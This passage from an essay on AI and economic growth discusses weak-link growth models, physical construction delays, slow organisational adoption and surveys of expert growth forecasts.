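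Suppose that processing invoices accounts for 5% of the value of output, and AI starts doing unlimited amounts of it for free. The gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here applies to tasks instead of labour and compute. If *s* is the share of output that the free tasks account for, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output is multiplied by 1/0.95, a rise of 5.3%. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is about 0.43, and output rises by only 2.2%. The formula comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* applies it to software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and to all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third.

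| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| 5% (the invoices) | 1.02x | 1.05x | 1.17x |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 95% | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

These gains are on the low side because the calculation assumes that everyone who used to do the free tasks stays idle. If the people and equipment that processed invoices moved to other tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by 10.8% at σ = 0.5 and 7.6% at σ = 0.3. Even with this correction, an unlimited amount of one thing adds little to output while everything else stays scarce.

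Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. In their account, automation helps mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same rate on the tasks already automated, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown 87% less. Further improvements on those tasks alone would soon have added very little.

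The data behind this are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". From those estimates, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

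They then simulate the future, with σ at 0.3 and AI automating both production and research. On one path, machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be with constant 2% growth. On the other path, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, when incomes are 2.4 times what they would be with constant 2% growth. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

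The fast path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, but the real economy has not grown that fast, so a similar acceleration that began now would presumably happen some years later than the path shows. Jones and Tonetti also warn that their numbers may change, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives 13% for the fast path in 2040.

Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a quantity that is roughly

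Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

where *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks, *x* is how fast the share of tasks that people do is shrinking, and *g* is the growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so their share shrank by about 1.7% a year. With *h* at 0.5% and *g* at 3%, Φ comes out just under 1. On the fast path the human share shrinks by 4% a year at first, and Φ is about 2.

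So even the slow path is close to the threshold, and the dispute is largely about *x*. If AI halved the human share of tasks within ten years, *x* would be about 7%, well beyond the fast path. Past automation can't rule this out, because human researchers had to invent each kind of machine, one at a time. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

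The value of σ is also uncertain, and it matters more as automation spreads. It is probably higher over decades than over a year or two, as it is for labour and capital.

A few tasks might never be automated. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in their model eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The economy could be far richer by then. If 95% of output became free to produce, the economy would be 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3, equivalent to 65 years of 2% growth, and 20 times as large at σ = 0.5.

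Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He adds that weak links may also make the risks arrive sooner, because someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage by breaking one link, long before AI had strengthened all the others.

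### Building things takes time

Even if AI could design a power station for free, construction would still take years. Some economists who took part in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cited the many years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories as a reason to expect modest growth. Much of science faces similar delays. Automated biologists would need laboratories and equipment, and they would have to wait for cells to grow and test new drugs on people.

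AI could raise output substantially even without robots. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could by definition take over all white-collar work, which is close to the cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's example. In that example, making cognitive work free would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5. Spread over ten years, this would add between 1.8 and 4.1 percentage points to annual growth, enough to double or triple the usual American rate. The boom would end once all cognitive work had been automated, unless machines had begun to do physical work as well.

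The number of robots would then matter more than their design. Suppose factories build a million robots in the first year, each able to do one person's work, and output doubles every year. The factories would take ten years to build the first billion. If output doubled every two years instead, they would take more than 17. In both cases, half of the robots would be built in the last year or two, so an economy could look fairly ordinary for most of a decade and then change very quickly.

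Physical delays therefore explain a late start better than a permanently small effect. Once robots can build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, the time it takes to build things determines how fast the economy grows. In the earlier example of self-reproducing machinery, the stock grew by 15% a year, which doubles it every five years. Automated researchers could shorten this doubling time by designing robots that are cheaper and quicker to make. They might also get more out of existing equipment by running it for longer hours or by guiding less skilled workers through difficult jobs. Some steps would still be slow, because concrete has to set, mines take a long time to open, and even an AI that reasons much faster than a geologist has to wait for drilling.

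### How quickly organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages: inventing better AI methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and changing firms and laws so that the products become profitable. They argue that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Automated AI research would speed up the first stage, but the later stages would still be slow, so they expect the economic effects to take decades however fast AI methods improve.

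People who expect a slow effect cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from just installing electric motors. The benefits came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Computers had an effect sooner, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that it still took 15 years to show up clearly in the data.

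Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as assessing the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a warning at that point is of little use to the doctor.

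Counting users can overstate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours it affected. If people used the same AI in half of all working hours, productivity would rise by 12.5%. That gain would add 1.2 percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years to reach, but only 0.3 if it took 40.

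People disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the early rush was mostly curiosity, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

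More recent data on adoption are mixed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), last updated in November, firms have quickly adopted language models for writing text, and about a quarter of individual users use AI daily. But on balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. That figure may be low partly because so many firms already use some AI, and it doesn't measure how much more work those firms will give to AI.

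People can also use AI without letting it run things. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that some offices still require documents to be signed in pen and faxed, four decades after the same people began doing business by email.

The precedents may not apply to AI that can do a whole job. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could plan a factory's new layout, write the software, retrain the staff and answer the regulator's questions. If it learned new work as easily as a good employee, a firm might need little reorganisation to use it, because the process would be much like hiring, which firms already know how to do. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies around AI instead of waiting for old ones to change.

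Competition might then force the rest to follow. In her discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes a future in which chief executives are in charge in name only and must let AI make their decisions, because every rival does. Cotra and Narayanan agree that companies are heading towards heavy dependence on AI, but Narayanan thinks this will happen gradually, over decades. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, technologik complains that people too quickly dismiss court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition by citing competitive pressure. Competition is indeed weak in places such as hospitals, schools and courts, where an organisation can be slow for years without losing its customers.

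Cotra also argues that explosive consequences could begin wherever people face the fewest restrictions, even if AI takes decades to replace the last lawyer. An AI company is one such place, and military research and chip design could be others if governments saw them as urgent. Growth in the economy as a whole would still depend on the slower sectors, especially if their work is a weak link for other sectors.

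Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it builds its own successors. This concession matters because full automation of AI research would amount to the same thing. They are confident that outside obstacles would still slow everything down, but they base this on experience with technologies that could not help remove those obstacles.

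### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It asked for general forecasts and for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth in US output.

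| Group | General forecast, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even people who work on AI expected rapid progress to make growth only modestly faster than in the post-war boom, when US growth averaged about 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973. The general forecasts are a little higher than most official ones, which are closer to 2%.

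The respondents were very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario. For the late 2040s, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth above 7%. The fast path in Jones and Tonetti's simulations would be well outside this range by 2040. Economists also expected rapid progress to change the labour market more than the growth rate. The share of adults in work or looking for it would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI would account for roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs.

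In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Some added that trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration would offset part of the gain, or that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. That record is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from economies without machines that could do nearly all of their work.

Experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. New evidence that AI research is speeding up might therefore change their growth forecasts only a little. The survey closed before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the 14% chance economists gave to rapid progress may be out of date.

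The long-run forecasts are harder to defend than the short-run ones. Slow adoption and construction could easily keep growth near 3% until 2030. But the rapid scenario assumes that AI and robots are as cheap and reliable as people by 2030, which removes many of the weak links, and by the late 2040s firms would have had 15 to 20 years to build the robots and reorganise around them. After that long, computers had begun to show up in the statistics, but electricity had not. Growth of only 3.5% would therefore require AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did, or some other limit to hold growth back.
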